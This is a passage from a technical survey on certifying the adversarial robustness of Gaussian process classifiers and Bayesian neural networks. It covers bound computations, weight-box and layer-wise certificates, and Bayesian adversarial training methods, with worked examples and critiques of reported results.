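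The variance is harder to bound because it is quadratic in the kernel values. Finding an upper bound is a convex problem that standard software can solve. Computing the exact lower bound is NP-hard, so Blaas and colleagues use a looser one, which requires solving about two linear programs per training point.

The bounds on the mean and variance then give bounds on the class probability. With the probit curve, an alternative to the logistic one, the averaged probability has a formula:

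$$\pi(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1+v(x)}}\right).$$

Suppose the mean in the box is between 0.5 and 2 and the variance is between 0.2 and 1.5. The probability is lowest when the smallest mean occurs with the largest variance, which gives $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2.5})=0.62$. It is highest, at 0.97, when the largest mean occurs with the smallest variance. Since 0.62 is above one half, no attack in the box can change the label. If the smallest mean were −0.5, the probability would be lowest with the smallest variance instead, at 0.32.

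In this formula, the probability is above one half exactly when the latent mean is positive, so with two classes a certificate for the label depends only on that mean, however uncertain the GP is. The variance determines how far an attacker can lower the confidence, or raise it in the wrong class, which matters for a system that rejects uncertain inputs.

The bounds are often too loose at first, so the method refines them by branch and bound:

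1. Compute a lower bound on the minimum probability in the box. Also evaluate the GP at some point in the box, since the minimum can't be higher than the value there.
2. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 0.01, cut the box in half along a randomly chosen feature.
3. Repeat with whichever remaining box has the lowest lower bound, and ignore any box that can't contain the minimum.

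As the boxes shrink, the straight lines fit the kernel more closely and the two numbers approach each other. Blaas and colleagues prove that the two come within any chosen tolerance of each other after finitely many cuts. The lower bound is valid at every stage, so one can also stop early.

Although the number of boxes is finite, it may be too large to be practical. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with the number of features the attacker can change. Cutting each of 10 features once makes 1,024 boxes, and cutting each of MNIST's 784 pixels once would make about $10^{236}$. For more than two classes, the method also divides the latent space into a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of classes.

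### Hidden adversarial examples and better posteriors

To limit computation, Patanè and colleagues reduced the images to 14 by 14 pixels and let the attacker change only a salient patch, such as 10 pixels of a digit. Their GPs, trained on 1,000 examples, reached about 98% accuracy in distinguishing threes from eights, 90% for T-shirts and shirts, and 93% for spam detection using 11 email features.

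They compared their exact ranges with a gradient attack on the GP's mean. In the earlier paper's two test images, the attacker could alter 10 pixels of an eight and 3 pixels of a three. Blaas and colleagues found adversarial examples for both, but the gradient attack missed them even when it could give those pixels any brightness. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the attack failed because the gradient at the test point led away from the nearest region of the other class. On a picture of a shirt, it changed the label but underestimated how far the probability could fall.

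The range can also be used to compare ways of approximating the posterior. Blaas and colleagues compared the Laplace approximation with expectation propagation (EP), which fits its Gaussian to the whole posterior, not just around its peak. For 50 test inputs per dataset, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest probability when $\gamma$ was 0.1. They also measured how far each approximation was from HMC.

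| Dataset | Distance from HMC, Laplace | Distance from HMC, EP | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy data | 1.04 | 0.14 | EP about 5 times better |
| MNIST, 3 and 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 | EP about 5 times better |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 | EP slightly better |

They conclude that a more accurate posterior makes a GP more robust. The ordering of the results is consistent with this, but three datasets and two methods are limited evidence. The measure is also ambiguous, because a very confident prediction has a small gap even if its latent mean moves a lot. On the logistic curve, a fall in the latent mean from 6 to 4 lowers the probability by 0.02, while a fall from 2 to 0 lowers it by 0.38. EP might therefore have scored better partly because it was more confident. The gap also doesn't show how many labels an attacker could change.

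For sparse GPs, Patanè and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 7,500 and the number of inducing points from 100 to 500. With two of the three sparse methods, more training images generally made the predictions more robust, though one became numerically unstable above 2,500 images. With the third, the type that Smith and colleagues use, robustness fell slightly on MNIST and did not change on clothing. The number of inducing points made little difference. This need not contradict the credit results, where adding inducing points was very harmful. Branch and bound removes most of the looseness that extra points add, and the attacker here makes small changes to a patch, whereas the attacker in the credit experiments makes arbitrary changes to a few features.

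### Bounding a randomly drawn function

An earlier method concerns the individual functions that a GP averages over. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, draw a function $f$ from the posterior and bound the probability that it falls by more than $\delta$ somewhere in a box $T$ around the test input $x$:

$$P\big(\text{there is an } x'\in T \text{ with } f(x)-f(x')>\delta\big).$$

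The guarantee must hold at all points jointly, because the attacker here may look at the drawn function before choosing the worst input for it. If a function is independently safe at each of ten points with probability 0.85, it is safe at all ten with probability only 0.197. The nearest-pair bound of Maeshima and Otsuka is pointwise, since the classifier there draws its value after the attacker has chosen an input.

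The proof splits the fall into the change in the mean and a random part with mean zero. Let $a$ be the largest fall in the mean over the box, $b$ an upper bound on the expected maximum of the random part, and $\xi$ the largest variance of $f(x)-f(x')$. The Borell–TIS inequality limits how far the maximum of a Gaussian process can exceed its expected value, and it gives

$$P\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\delta-a-b)^2}{2\xi}\right),$$

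provided that $\delta$ is larger than $a+b$. With $\delta=1$, $a=0.2$, $b=0.3$ and $\xi=0.04$, the bound is 0.044. If $b$ were 0.8, there would be no guarantee at all. In a two-dimensional test, Cardelli and colleagues compared the bound with 10,000 sampled functions and found it looser where the variance was high.

This bound suits a system that predicts with one sampled function. Branch and bound is better for a classifier that averages over functions, because it applies to the averaged prediction and gives a definite result rather than a probability. The method of Smith and colleagues also gives a definite result, and it covers unseen inputs, but it applies only to the mean and to attacks that change few features.

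Cardelli and colleagues also tested whether variance reveals attacks. They used GPs that correspond to infinitely wide ReLU networks, and looked for the highest variance an attacker could cause by changing one patch of a digit, relative to the variance at the original image. This ratio rose as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images, which would make attacks easier to notice. But it fell quickly as the corresponding network went from one layer to ten, and then levelled off. They examined only three digits, and an attacker need not choose the change that maximises variance. Still, the results suggest that a variance threshold may work less well for deep networks, even when inference is exact.

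### The distance to modern image classifiers

These guarantees are all far from covering a modern image classifier. The largest image tests used two classes and at most 7,500 training images, and the box method let the attacker change only a patch. CIFAR-10, itself a small benchmark, has ten classes and 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 colour values. The computation needed for exact GP inference grows with the cube of the number of training points, so going from 1,000 images to 50,000 multiplies it by 125,000. With a tolerance of 0.01, the grid for ten classes would have on the order of $10^{20}$ cells.

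Sparse approximations reduce the first computational burden but not the exponential ones. Smith and colleagues hope that the links between wide networks and GPs will eventually let them extend their bound to some deep networks, but their method needs a kernel that depends only on distance, and the kernel of a wide ReLU network doesn't. Even switching to another distance-based kernel can remove the guarantee. When they replaced the squared-exponential kernel with the rougher exponential kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|/\ell)$, on small digit images, the one-pixel bound rose from 1.88 to 5.74, well above the 3.18 needed for a confident flip.

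## Certifying a Bayesian neural network around an input

The guarantees for Gaussian processes depend on the output being Gaussian, and a BNN's output generally isn't, even if its weights are. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) therefore certifies BNNs using the distribution over their weights. It defines two kinds of robustness and gives upper and lower bounds on both.

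### Robust networks and robust decisions

Let $T$ be the set of inputs that an attacker can reach from a test input with true label $y$, usually everything within an $L_\infty$ budget. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network is right on the whole of $T$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}=P_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\big(\text{network } w \text{ outputs } y \text{ for every } x\in T\big).$$

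Like the earlier bound on a randomly drawn GP function, it suits a system that predicts with one sample, and it holds even if the attacker sees that sample first. Decision robustness means that the averaged prediction is correct everywhere in $T$.

A robust averaged decision does not imply a high $P_{\text{safe}}$, or vice versa. Suppose a posterior consists of three equally probable networks, and each gives the true class a probability of 0.9 everywhere in $T$ except near one weak spot, where the probability drops to 0.2. If the weak spots do not overlap, the average never falls below $(0.2+0.9+0.9)/3\approx0.67$, so with two classes the decision is robust. But $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0 because every network misclassifies some point in $T$.

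Suppose that networks with 90% of the posterior mass assign the true class probability 0.51 everywhere in $T$, and the rest assign it 0 at one point. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.9, but the average probability at that point is 0.46 and the predicted label is wrong. Requiring each network to assign the true class a higher probability can prevent this error. If networks with at least 65% of the posterior mass assign it 0.8 or more throughout $T$, the average is at least 0.52 and the label is correct everywhere in $T$.

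### Boxes in weight space

Checking every network in a continuous posterior one by one is impossible, so Wicker and colleagues check whole boxes of networks at a time:

1. Draw weights $w_i$ from the posterior.
2. Put a box around them by letting each weight vary by a chosen number of standard deviations.
3. Compute a range that contains the output of every network in the box on every input in $T$.
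4. Keep the box if the whole range corresponds to the right label.
5. Repeat, then add up the posterior probability of the boxes kept.

The total is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. For a mean-field Gaussian posterior, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight. If boxes overlap, the total needs a correction so that it doesn't count any network twice.

Interval propagation is the simplest way to do step 3. If a weight lies between −1 and 2 and its input between 1 and 3, their product lies between −3 and 6, because the extremes always occur at endpoints of the two intervals. Adding such intervals gives the range of each unit's input, and applying the ReLU to the two ends of that range gives the range of its output. The calculation is fast, but the ranges widen at each layer because it treats quantities that depend on each other as if they varied separately. Linear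 propagation carries linear upper and lower bounds through the layers instead of intervals, which usually gives tighter ranges but takes longer.

A network with one uncertain weight shows how the bounds work. Let the score be $\max(0,wx)-1$, converted to the probability of the true class by the logistic function, so that the label is right if $wx>1$. The posterior of $w$ is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The test input is 1 and the budget 0.2, so $T$ runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The label is right on all of $T$ exactly when $w>1.25$, which gives a true $P_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.933. With boxes of plus or minus one standard deviation, three draws give:

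| Draw | Box | Range of $wx$ on $T$ | Proved safe? | New posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.6 to 2.6 | 1.28 to 3.12 | Yes | 0.673 |
| 2.7 | 2.2 to 3.2 | 1.76 to 3.84 | Yes | 0.107 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 0.80 to 2.40 | No | 0.189 |

The lower bound is $0.673+0.107=0.78$. The third box adds nothing to it, although most of the networks in that box are safe.

To find an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, the method looks for boxes in which every network fails. It runs FGSM or PGD against the sampled network to find a damaging input, then checks whether every network in the box gets that input wrong. For example, a sampled weight of 0.7 gives a box from 0.2 to 1.2. At $x=0.8$, $wx$ is at most 0.96 in this box, so every network there is wrong. The box has probability 0.055, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at most 0.945. The bound is still valid if the attack is weak, but it is looser.

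The bound on the averaged prediction uses every box, safe or not:

$$\min_{x\in T}\mathbb{E}_w\,p(y\mid x,w)\;\ge\;\sum_i P(J_i)\min_{x\in T,\;w\in J_i}p(y\mid x,w),$$

where the $J_i$ are boxes that don't overlap. Networks outside the boxes count as giving the true class a probability of 0. (For an upper bound, they count as 1, and each minimum becomes a maximum.) In the example, the lowest probabilities in the three boxes are 0.57, 0.75 and 0.45, where the second value applies to the part that the first box doesn't cover. The bound is $0.673\times0.57+0.107\times0.75+0.189\times0.45=0.55$. The averaged label is therefore safe, and the true minimum is about 0.64. Without the third box the bound would be 0.46, which is too low to certify the label.

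This bound minimizes over $x$ separately in each box, as if the attacker could use a different input against each group of networks. A real attacker has to choose one input for all of them. The bound therefore does not capture the benefit of averaging over networks that fail in different directions. For the three networks with different weak spots, it gives 0.2, while the true minimum is 0.67. In the earlier linear example, where the second weight keeps its prior, the averaged probability stays at 0.56 or above for any $x_2$ between −20 and 20, but the bound is only about 0.12, even in the limit of infinitely many tiny boxes.

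### The difficulty of scale

A box extending 3 standard deviations either side of the posterior mean holds 99.73% of the probability for one weight. With 10,000 independent weights, it holds $0.9973^{10{,}000}$, about 2 in a trillion. To hold 90%, the box has to extend about 4.4 standard deviations in each direction. A box centred on a random draw from the posterior has to extend about 6.2, because the draw is off-centre in nearly every weight. Using more boxes doesn't solve the problem either. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

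Wide boxes are also hard to prove safe, because they include networks in which every weight is extreme in the most harmful direction at once. Suppose a unit adds up 100 independent weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sum has a standard deviation of only 0.1, because most of the variation cancels, but a box that lets each weight move 4.4 standard deviations from its mean lets the sum move by 4.4 in either direction.

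Box certificates therefore work best when the posterior is very narrow. In six MNIST networks from the 2020 paper by Wicker and others that introduced the method, the weights had standard deviations of about 0.00001. Sampling such a posterior gives almost the same network every time, but the Bayesian arguments for robustness depend on the sampled networks making different predictions.

Sampling avoids the problem of scale if one accepts a small chance of error. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates $P_{\text{safe}}$ by drawing networks and analysing each with methods for ordinary networks. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,060 draws are enough to estimate $P_{\text{safe}}$ to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, however many weights there are. Wicker and colleagues object that such estimates may not be enough where safety is critical, but the objection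 isn't very strong, since about 2,900 draws reduce the chance of an error larger than 0.05 to one in a million. Checking each network exactly is harder, but a check that sometimes fails to prove a safe network safe still gives a valid lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

### Reported results for fixed boxes

The largest test in the 2023 preprint is of a collision-avoidance system that tells an aircraft whether and how sharply to turn. The system consists of 40 BNNs, each with one hidden layer of 125 units. Wicker and colleagues divided all possible encounters into 1.8 million input regions and used five weight boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations for each region. They report that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is above 0.98 in 74.0% of the regions and below 0.05 in 20.6%. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so many of its correct answers were not robust. Advice to turn sharply was certified safe least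 often, in 53% to 55% of cases, which they attribute to a shortage of training examples.

However, the method's formula can't produce these results from the stated boxes. Even with only 1,000 independent weights, a box of 2.5 standard deviations holds at most 4 millionths of the posterior, so five boxes can't prove a $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.00002. The same problem affects the preprint's MNIST network, which has about 100,000 weights. The lower bound on its averaged probability should be effectively zero, but the preprint reports an average above 0.5 at a budget of 0.075. The preprint also claims that three boxes certified 53.8% of 250 images at a budget of 2/255 for its traffic-sign network, which has 471,000 parameters.

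Batten and colleagues found a related error in the code for the 2020 paper. For each weight, the code calculated the total probability covered by the boxes, then multiplied these probabilities together. Suppose two independent weights have posteriors symmetric about zero, and one box contains all points where both weights are positive and another all points where both are negative. Each box holds a quarter of the posterior, so the correct total is 0.5. But the boxes together cover all values of each weight, so the code would give $1\times1=1$. It isn't clear whether the same error affected the preprint, or whether its boxes were wider than stated.

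In the published version, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025) replaced most of these experiments and varied the width of the boxes. For collision avoidance, a single box around a draw from a variational posterior can give a lower bound of about 0.8 on $P_{\text{safe}}$. The formula allows this if the box is wide enough, which with 1,000 weights means at least 3.7 standard deviations.

HMC represents the posterior as a finite list of networks, so each box shrinks to a single network and step 3 only has to handle the range of inputs. It needs many more samples, because each accounts for only a small share of the total. In the preprint's collision tests, HMC had higher certified bounds than variational inference. Wicker and colleagues take this as support for the view that HMC is more robust, but the test is also easier for HMC, because its bounds lose nothing to uncertainty within a box.

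On MNIST, the published version compares three kinds of variational inference on a network with 100 hidden units. With ordinary training, the certified $P_{\text{safe}}$ was low even at a budget of 0.001. Training that accounts for the attacker gave useful bounds at 0.1. Of the three methods, Bayes by Backprop consistently did worst, probably because its posterior was wider.

Depth lowered the bounds more than width did. At a budget of 0.001, ordinary training gave bounds above 0.7 for one-layer networks of every width, but much lower bounds for deeper networks. The high one-layer bounds are hard to reconcile with the low bounds in the comparison of inference methods, which used the same budget. With adversarial training, bounds at a budget of 0.03 began to fall only for wide networks with three layers. Each extra layer adds a round of interval arithmetic, which can loosen the bound, so a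 lower bound need not mean that the network is easier to attack.

Image size also matters. The method still gave nontrivial bounds for chest X-rays of 128 by 128 pixels. On a three-class set of German traffic signs, a network with 96% accuracy had useful certificates only up to a budget of 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the smallest change to a pixel value in an 8-bit image is 0.0039, so an attacker with this budget couldn't change a stored 8-bit image.

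An upper bound on the highest class probability can also certify uncertainty. If the bound is below a chosen threshold, no perturbation within the budget can make the averaged classifier confident. Within that budget, this would rule out the attack in which Feng and colleagues made a classifier confidently recognise pictures of clothing as digits. Wicker and colleagues could certify an X-ray classifier as uncertain on many images of digits and clothing, though only at small budgets and more often on digits than on clothing. They could not obtain useful certificates of this kind with X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels.

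### Boxes that grow

With fixed boxes, the user must choose a single width for all images, which is too small for some and too large for others. Batten and colleagues instead start with a small box and enlarge it step by step until the safety check fails. A refined version uses the gradient of the score with respect to each weight to extend the box further in directions that help the right class or make no difference, and less in harmful ones.

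They compared the methods using the same number of safety checks per image and a corrected version of the 2020 code. The table shows the average certified $P_{\text{safe}}$ over test images, in per cent.

| Network | Accuracy | Budget | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 128 | 96 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 512 | 94 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
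| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 96 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 512 | 82 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 68 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 72 | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

Growing boxes more than double the certificate for the one-layer networks but don't improve it for the largest network. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attack budget is zero and only the last three layers have uncertain weights. Even then, the best method's certificate averages 35.6% for a network with 72% accuracy. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the boxes, since the inputs aren't perturbed.

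Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, add up safe and unsafe boxes in the same way, but for a network with fixed weights and random inputs. They sample points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, fit a regression tree to split the space along it, and always refine the undecided box with the highest probability. Their method was up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound. This way of choosing boxes might also work for weight boxes, although a BNN has far more weights than their benchmarks have inputs.

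### Averaging one layer at a time

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoid weight boxes by using dynamic programming, which breaks a large problem into a sequence of smaller ones. For a network with $K$ hidden layers, let $V_K(z)$ be the averaged prediction when the last hidden layer has values $z$ and only the final layer's weights $W_K$ are random. Working backwards, they define

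$$V_{k-1}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{W_{k-1}}\big[V_k\big(\phi(W_{k-1}z)\big)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function and $W_{k-1}$ the weights between the two layers (offsets omitted). If the weights of different layers are independent, $V_0(x)$ is exactly the averaged prediction at input $x$.

The functions $V_k$ are too complicated to compute, so BNN-DP bounds each of them from above and below by functions made of linear pieces. This is practical because, for fixed $z$, the input to each unit is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights and therefore Gaussian itself. If it has mean $m$ and standard deviation $r$, the average output of a ReLU unit is

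$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\zeta)]=m\,\Phi(m/r)+r\,\varphi(m/r),$$

where $\zeta$ is the unit's input and $\varphi$ the standard normal density. This average is convex in $m$ and $r$, so a tangent plane bounds it from below, and a plane through suitable boundary points bounds it from above.

The sum of 100 weights from the earlier example now has its true standard deviation of 0.1. BNN-DP also averages over the weights before it minimises over $x$, so the attacker has to use one input against all networks. BNN-DP can therefore partly account for networks that fail in different directions.

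Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with a 2021 method by Berrada and colleagues, which cuts off each weight's Gaussian at 3 or 5 standard deviations. For a BNN with two hidden layers of 48 units, cutting at 3 standard deviations leaves 0.1% of the posterior, so the resulting certificate doesn't cover the original BNN. The table shows the largest $L_\infty$ budget that each method could certify, averaged over 100 test images.

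| Hidden layers | MNIST, BNN-DP | MNIST, cut at 5 | Fashion MNIST, BNN-DP | Fashion MNIST, cut at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 units | 0.0150 | 0.0090 | 0.0128 | 0.0077 |
| 1 of 512 units | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0044 |
| 2 of 256 units | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| 3 of 64 units | 0.0032 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 |

Adams and colleagues report an average improvement of 93% in the certified lower bound on Fashion MNIST. The rounded budgets for all eight networks they tested give an average improvement of about 86% over the cut at 5 and 69% over the cut at 3. This is a clear gain, especially as BNN-DP covers the whole posterior. But the certified budgets are still far below the 0.1 and 0.3 that researchers normally use to attack these datasets, and they shrink quickly as the networks get deeper.

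On convolutional networks, the truncated method certified larger budgets than BNN-DP but took over a hundred times as long. On CIFAR-10 the budgets were 0.00019 and 0.00011, both well under a hundredth of the usual 8/255. BNN-DP's bounds can also become very loose on regression tasks. For a noisy sine function, the certified range of the averaged output was 0.04 wide with one hidden layer and 14.2 wide with three layers of 256 units.

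### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the approximate posterior it was computed for. One computed for a mean-field Gaussian doesn't apply to the exact posterior or to HMC samples from the same network, and retraining the network makes any certificate obsolete.

A BNN-DP certificate may not cover the classifier that people run, because it bounds an average over infinitely many networks, whereas a computer averages perhaps 50. Suppose the certificate guarantees that the average probability of the true class is at least 0.55, and individual networks' probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the worst case, where the average is exactly 0.55, the mean of 50 fresh samples falls below one half about 12% of the time. A certificate for a fixed list of HMC samples avoids this problem if the system uses the same list for its predictions.

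Each certificate also covers only one region of inputs and one perturbation budget. A proof for a budget of 0.01 around one digit gives no guarantee at 0.02 or around another digit, so every image needs its own calculation. In the 2023 preprint, this took about 25 seconds for an MNIST image. If the image's true label is unknown, the calculation can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, but not that the prediction is correct.

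## Including the attacker in Bayesian training

On MNIST, the BNN certificates in the previous section reached a budget of 0.1 only when training took an attacker into account. Ordinary Bayesian inference doesn't do this. Its likelihood multiplies the probabilities that a network gives to the training labels, each at the exact training input:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)=\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

This formula doesn't depend on the network's behaviour a short distance from the training inputs, so only the prior can favour a robust network over a fragile one that fits the training data equally well.

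Suppose network A gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on each of 100 training images, but only 0.1 at the worst input within the budget. Network B gives it 0.97 on the images and at least 0.9 everywhere within the budget. If the two networks have equal prior probability, the fragile network A has $(0.99/0.97)^{100}=7.7$ times the posterior probability of B. Preferring A is reasonable for clean test images. Sampling the posterior more accurately wouldn't change this preference, because the likelihood describes clean data.

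The methods below put an attacker into the likelihood or the training objective. (The spectral penalty of Zhang and colleagues also changed how BNNs train, but it involved no attacker, and little robustness remained when Feng and colleagues re-tested it.)

### Adversarial training of a single network

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the single set of weights with the lowest loss on attacked images:

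$$\min_w\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(w,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the outer minimisation is normal training on the images that PGD finds. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, so minimising the total worst-case loss maximises the product of the worst-case probabilities. This product is $9^{100}$ times larger for network B than for network A.

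No posterior is involved. A Bayesian version therefore has to beat an adversarially trained single network, and not merely an undefended one, to show that averaging adds anything. (The evidential training of Sournac and colleagues also uses attacks without a posterior over weights.)

### Adv-BNN and its re-tests

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined adversarial training with mean-field variational inference. They look for the distribution $q$ over weights that maximises

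$$\sum_i\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i,w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The training objective is the usual variational one, with each training image replaced by an attacked one. The attacker must choose one perturbation per image for the whole distribution of networks. Liu and colleagues shrink the KL term when it is too strong for a small dataset or a large network, which makes the learned distribution harder to interpret as an approximate posterior.

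In the Adv-BNN experiments, a BNN without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary network. When both were trained adversarially, the BNN looked much more robust. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.035, Adv-BNN had a robust accuracy of 45.4%, against 31.1% for the ordinary network. On a 143-class subset of ImageNet, the figures at a budget of 0.01 were 39.3% and 23.0%.

Their PGD attack used the gradient of one newly sampled network at each step. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) instead averaged the gradient over many networks, and also tuned the single-network baseline. He tested only on STL-10, a set of 96 by 96 pixel photographs in ten classes. The table shows his results alongside the original baseline, in per cent.

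| Training | Attack | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.035 | Budget 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, original baseline | PGD | 63.2 | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| Single network, tuned | PGD | 53.9 | 30.6 | 10.8 |
| Adv-BNN | One network per step | 59.9 | 37.6 | 21.1 |
| Adv-BNN | Averaged gradients | 59.9 | 30.3 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, trained on the stronger attack | Averaged gradients | 53.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

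Under the stronger attack, the original Adv-BNN falls between the two single networks in every column. The tuned network lost 9 points of clean accuracy in becoming more robust, so Adv-BNN may simply be a different compromise between accuracy and robustness. Training Adv-BNN on the stronger attack put it slightly ahead of the tuned network, but Zimmermann notes that the training settings chosen could explain such a small lead.

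*Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk* (Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with averaged gradients. Adv-BNN's lead over the original baseline shrank from 14.3 points to 6.6 at a budget of 0.035, and at 0.07 Adv-BNN fell 2.2 points behind. Feng and colleagues recommend differentiating the loss of the averaged prediction instead of averaging gradients, so the remaining lead could shrink further under their attack. Most of Adv-BNN's robustness therefore comes from training on attacks, and averaging predictions contributes a small amount at most.

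### A worst-case likelihood

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, change the likelihood itself. For each training image they mix the probability of the true label on the clean image with its lowest probability anywhere within the budget:

$$p_{\mathrm{rob}}(y\mid x,w)=\lambda\,p(y\mid x,w)+(1-\lambda)\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}p(y\mid x+\delta,w).$$

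With $\lambda=0.25$, the value they used, network A scores 0.32 per image and network B scores 0.92. After 100 images the posterior favours B by a factor of more than $10^{45}$. Any method that approximates a posterior, including HMC, can use this likelihood.

It generally isn't a well-defined probability, although Wicker and colleagues call it one. Suppose there are two classes and the probability of class 1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 within the budget. The worst case is then 0.4 for class 1 and 0.1 for class 2, which add up to 0.5 rather than 1. Multiplying such scores by a prior still produces a distribution over networks that favours robust ones, but it doesn't come from conditioning on how the labels arose. Statisticians call this generalised Bayesian inference, and *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses it explicitly to define robust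 posteriors.

Unlike in Adv-BNN, the attacker here can choose a different perturbation for each sampled network. Other networks can't compensate for one network's weaknesses, so the method pushes each network to be robust by itself.

Computing the exact minimum is intractable for a neural network. PGD may miss the worst input and so overestimate the likelihood. Interval propagation gives a lower bound, which is tighter here than in the previous section because the weights are fixed and only the input varies. At the last layer, the method takes the lowest score for the true class and the highest for every other class.

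The same calculation certifies the trained classifier. It bounds the probabilities from each sampled network, averages the bounds, and checks that they guarantee the true class still has the highest probability. The certificate applies only to that set of sampled networks.

Wicker and colleagues compared three likelihoods under up to five approximate inference methods. They used networks with one hidden layer of 512 units for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

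| Dataset | Budget | Certified robust accuracy, best method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 75% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 50% |

These figures are for the likelihood computed with interval propagation. With the standard likelihood, certified accuracy on MNIST was zero for every inference method. When PGD was used to estimate the worst case in the likelihood, MNIST accuracy under a PGD attack rose to around 80%, but certified accuracy stayed at zero. A certified accuracy of zero means only that the interval bounds could not prove any robustness, since they are loose for networks trained without them.

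The certificates are stronger evidence than the PGD results, because Feng and colleagues found faults in this research group's attack code. However, the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget was 1/255, compared with the usual 8/255, and accuracy on clean images was only around 60%.

The weight on the worst case made a big difference. For one variational method on MNIST, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised certified accuracy by about 50 points. Wicker and colleagues also tried drawing the training budget from a continuous distribution. This raised accuracy under attack by 4 or 5 points with PGD training but worsened the results with interval propagation training.

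Both likelihoods were tested with the same inference method, so the comparison shows that the gain comes from training against the worst case. It can't show what averaging over networks adds, because it didn't include a baseline of one network trained the same way. Wicker and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 result as comparable to the best certified results for ordinary networks, which suggests that averaging added little.

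### Attack channels

An attacker may not always choose the worst perturbation, and the defender seldom knows what the attacker will do. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, October 2025) describes the attacker by a channel $p(x'\mid x,w)$, the probability that a clean input $x$ arrives as $x'$. The channel depends on the model parameters $w$ because the attacker may know the model. It can represent Gaussian noise, PGD with random settings, or a mixture of several attacks.

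To use the channel during training, they average each label's probability over possible attacks:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\;p(w)\prod_i\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,w)}\big[p(y_i\mid x',w)\big].$$

Bayesian training with an attack channel reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the channel always produces the worst-case input, the prior is flat, and we keep only the most probable weights. A channel that spreads its probability over many inputs gives weaker protection against rare attacks. An attack that always succeeds but has a probability of 1% lowers the likelihood by only about 1%, whereas a worst-case likelihood would drop to nearly zero.

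Arce and colleagues optimise a harsher objective than this formula, because they replace the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms. If half the attacks leave the true label with a probability of 0.99 and half with 0.01, the logarithm of the average is −0.69, but the average logarithm is −2.31. Their attacks also depend on the true label, unlike the channel in the formula, so the class probabilities again need not add up to 1.

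The channel can instead correct inputs at prediction time. The model then trains on clean data, and the defender infers which clean input the attacker started from:

$$p(y\mid x',\mathcal{D})\approx\mathbb{E}_{w\mid\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\mid x',w}\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big]\Big].$$

In the experiments, the candidates for $x$ are training images. Each gets a weight proportional to the probability that the channel would turn it into $x'$. The prediction is the weighted average of the network's predictions on the training images. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, for example, training images at distances 3 and 4 from $x'$ get weights of 0.97 and 0.03. The network never classifies the attacked image, so the method is close to a nearest-neighbour classifier.

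This "offline" version weights every sampled network equally. An "online" version gives more weight to networks under which the observed input is more probable, as Bayes' rule requires if the attack depends on the network.

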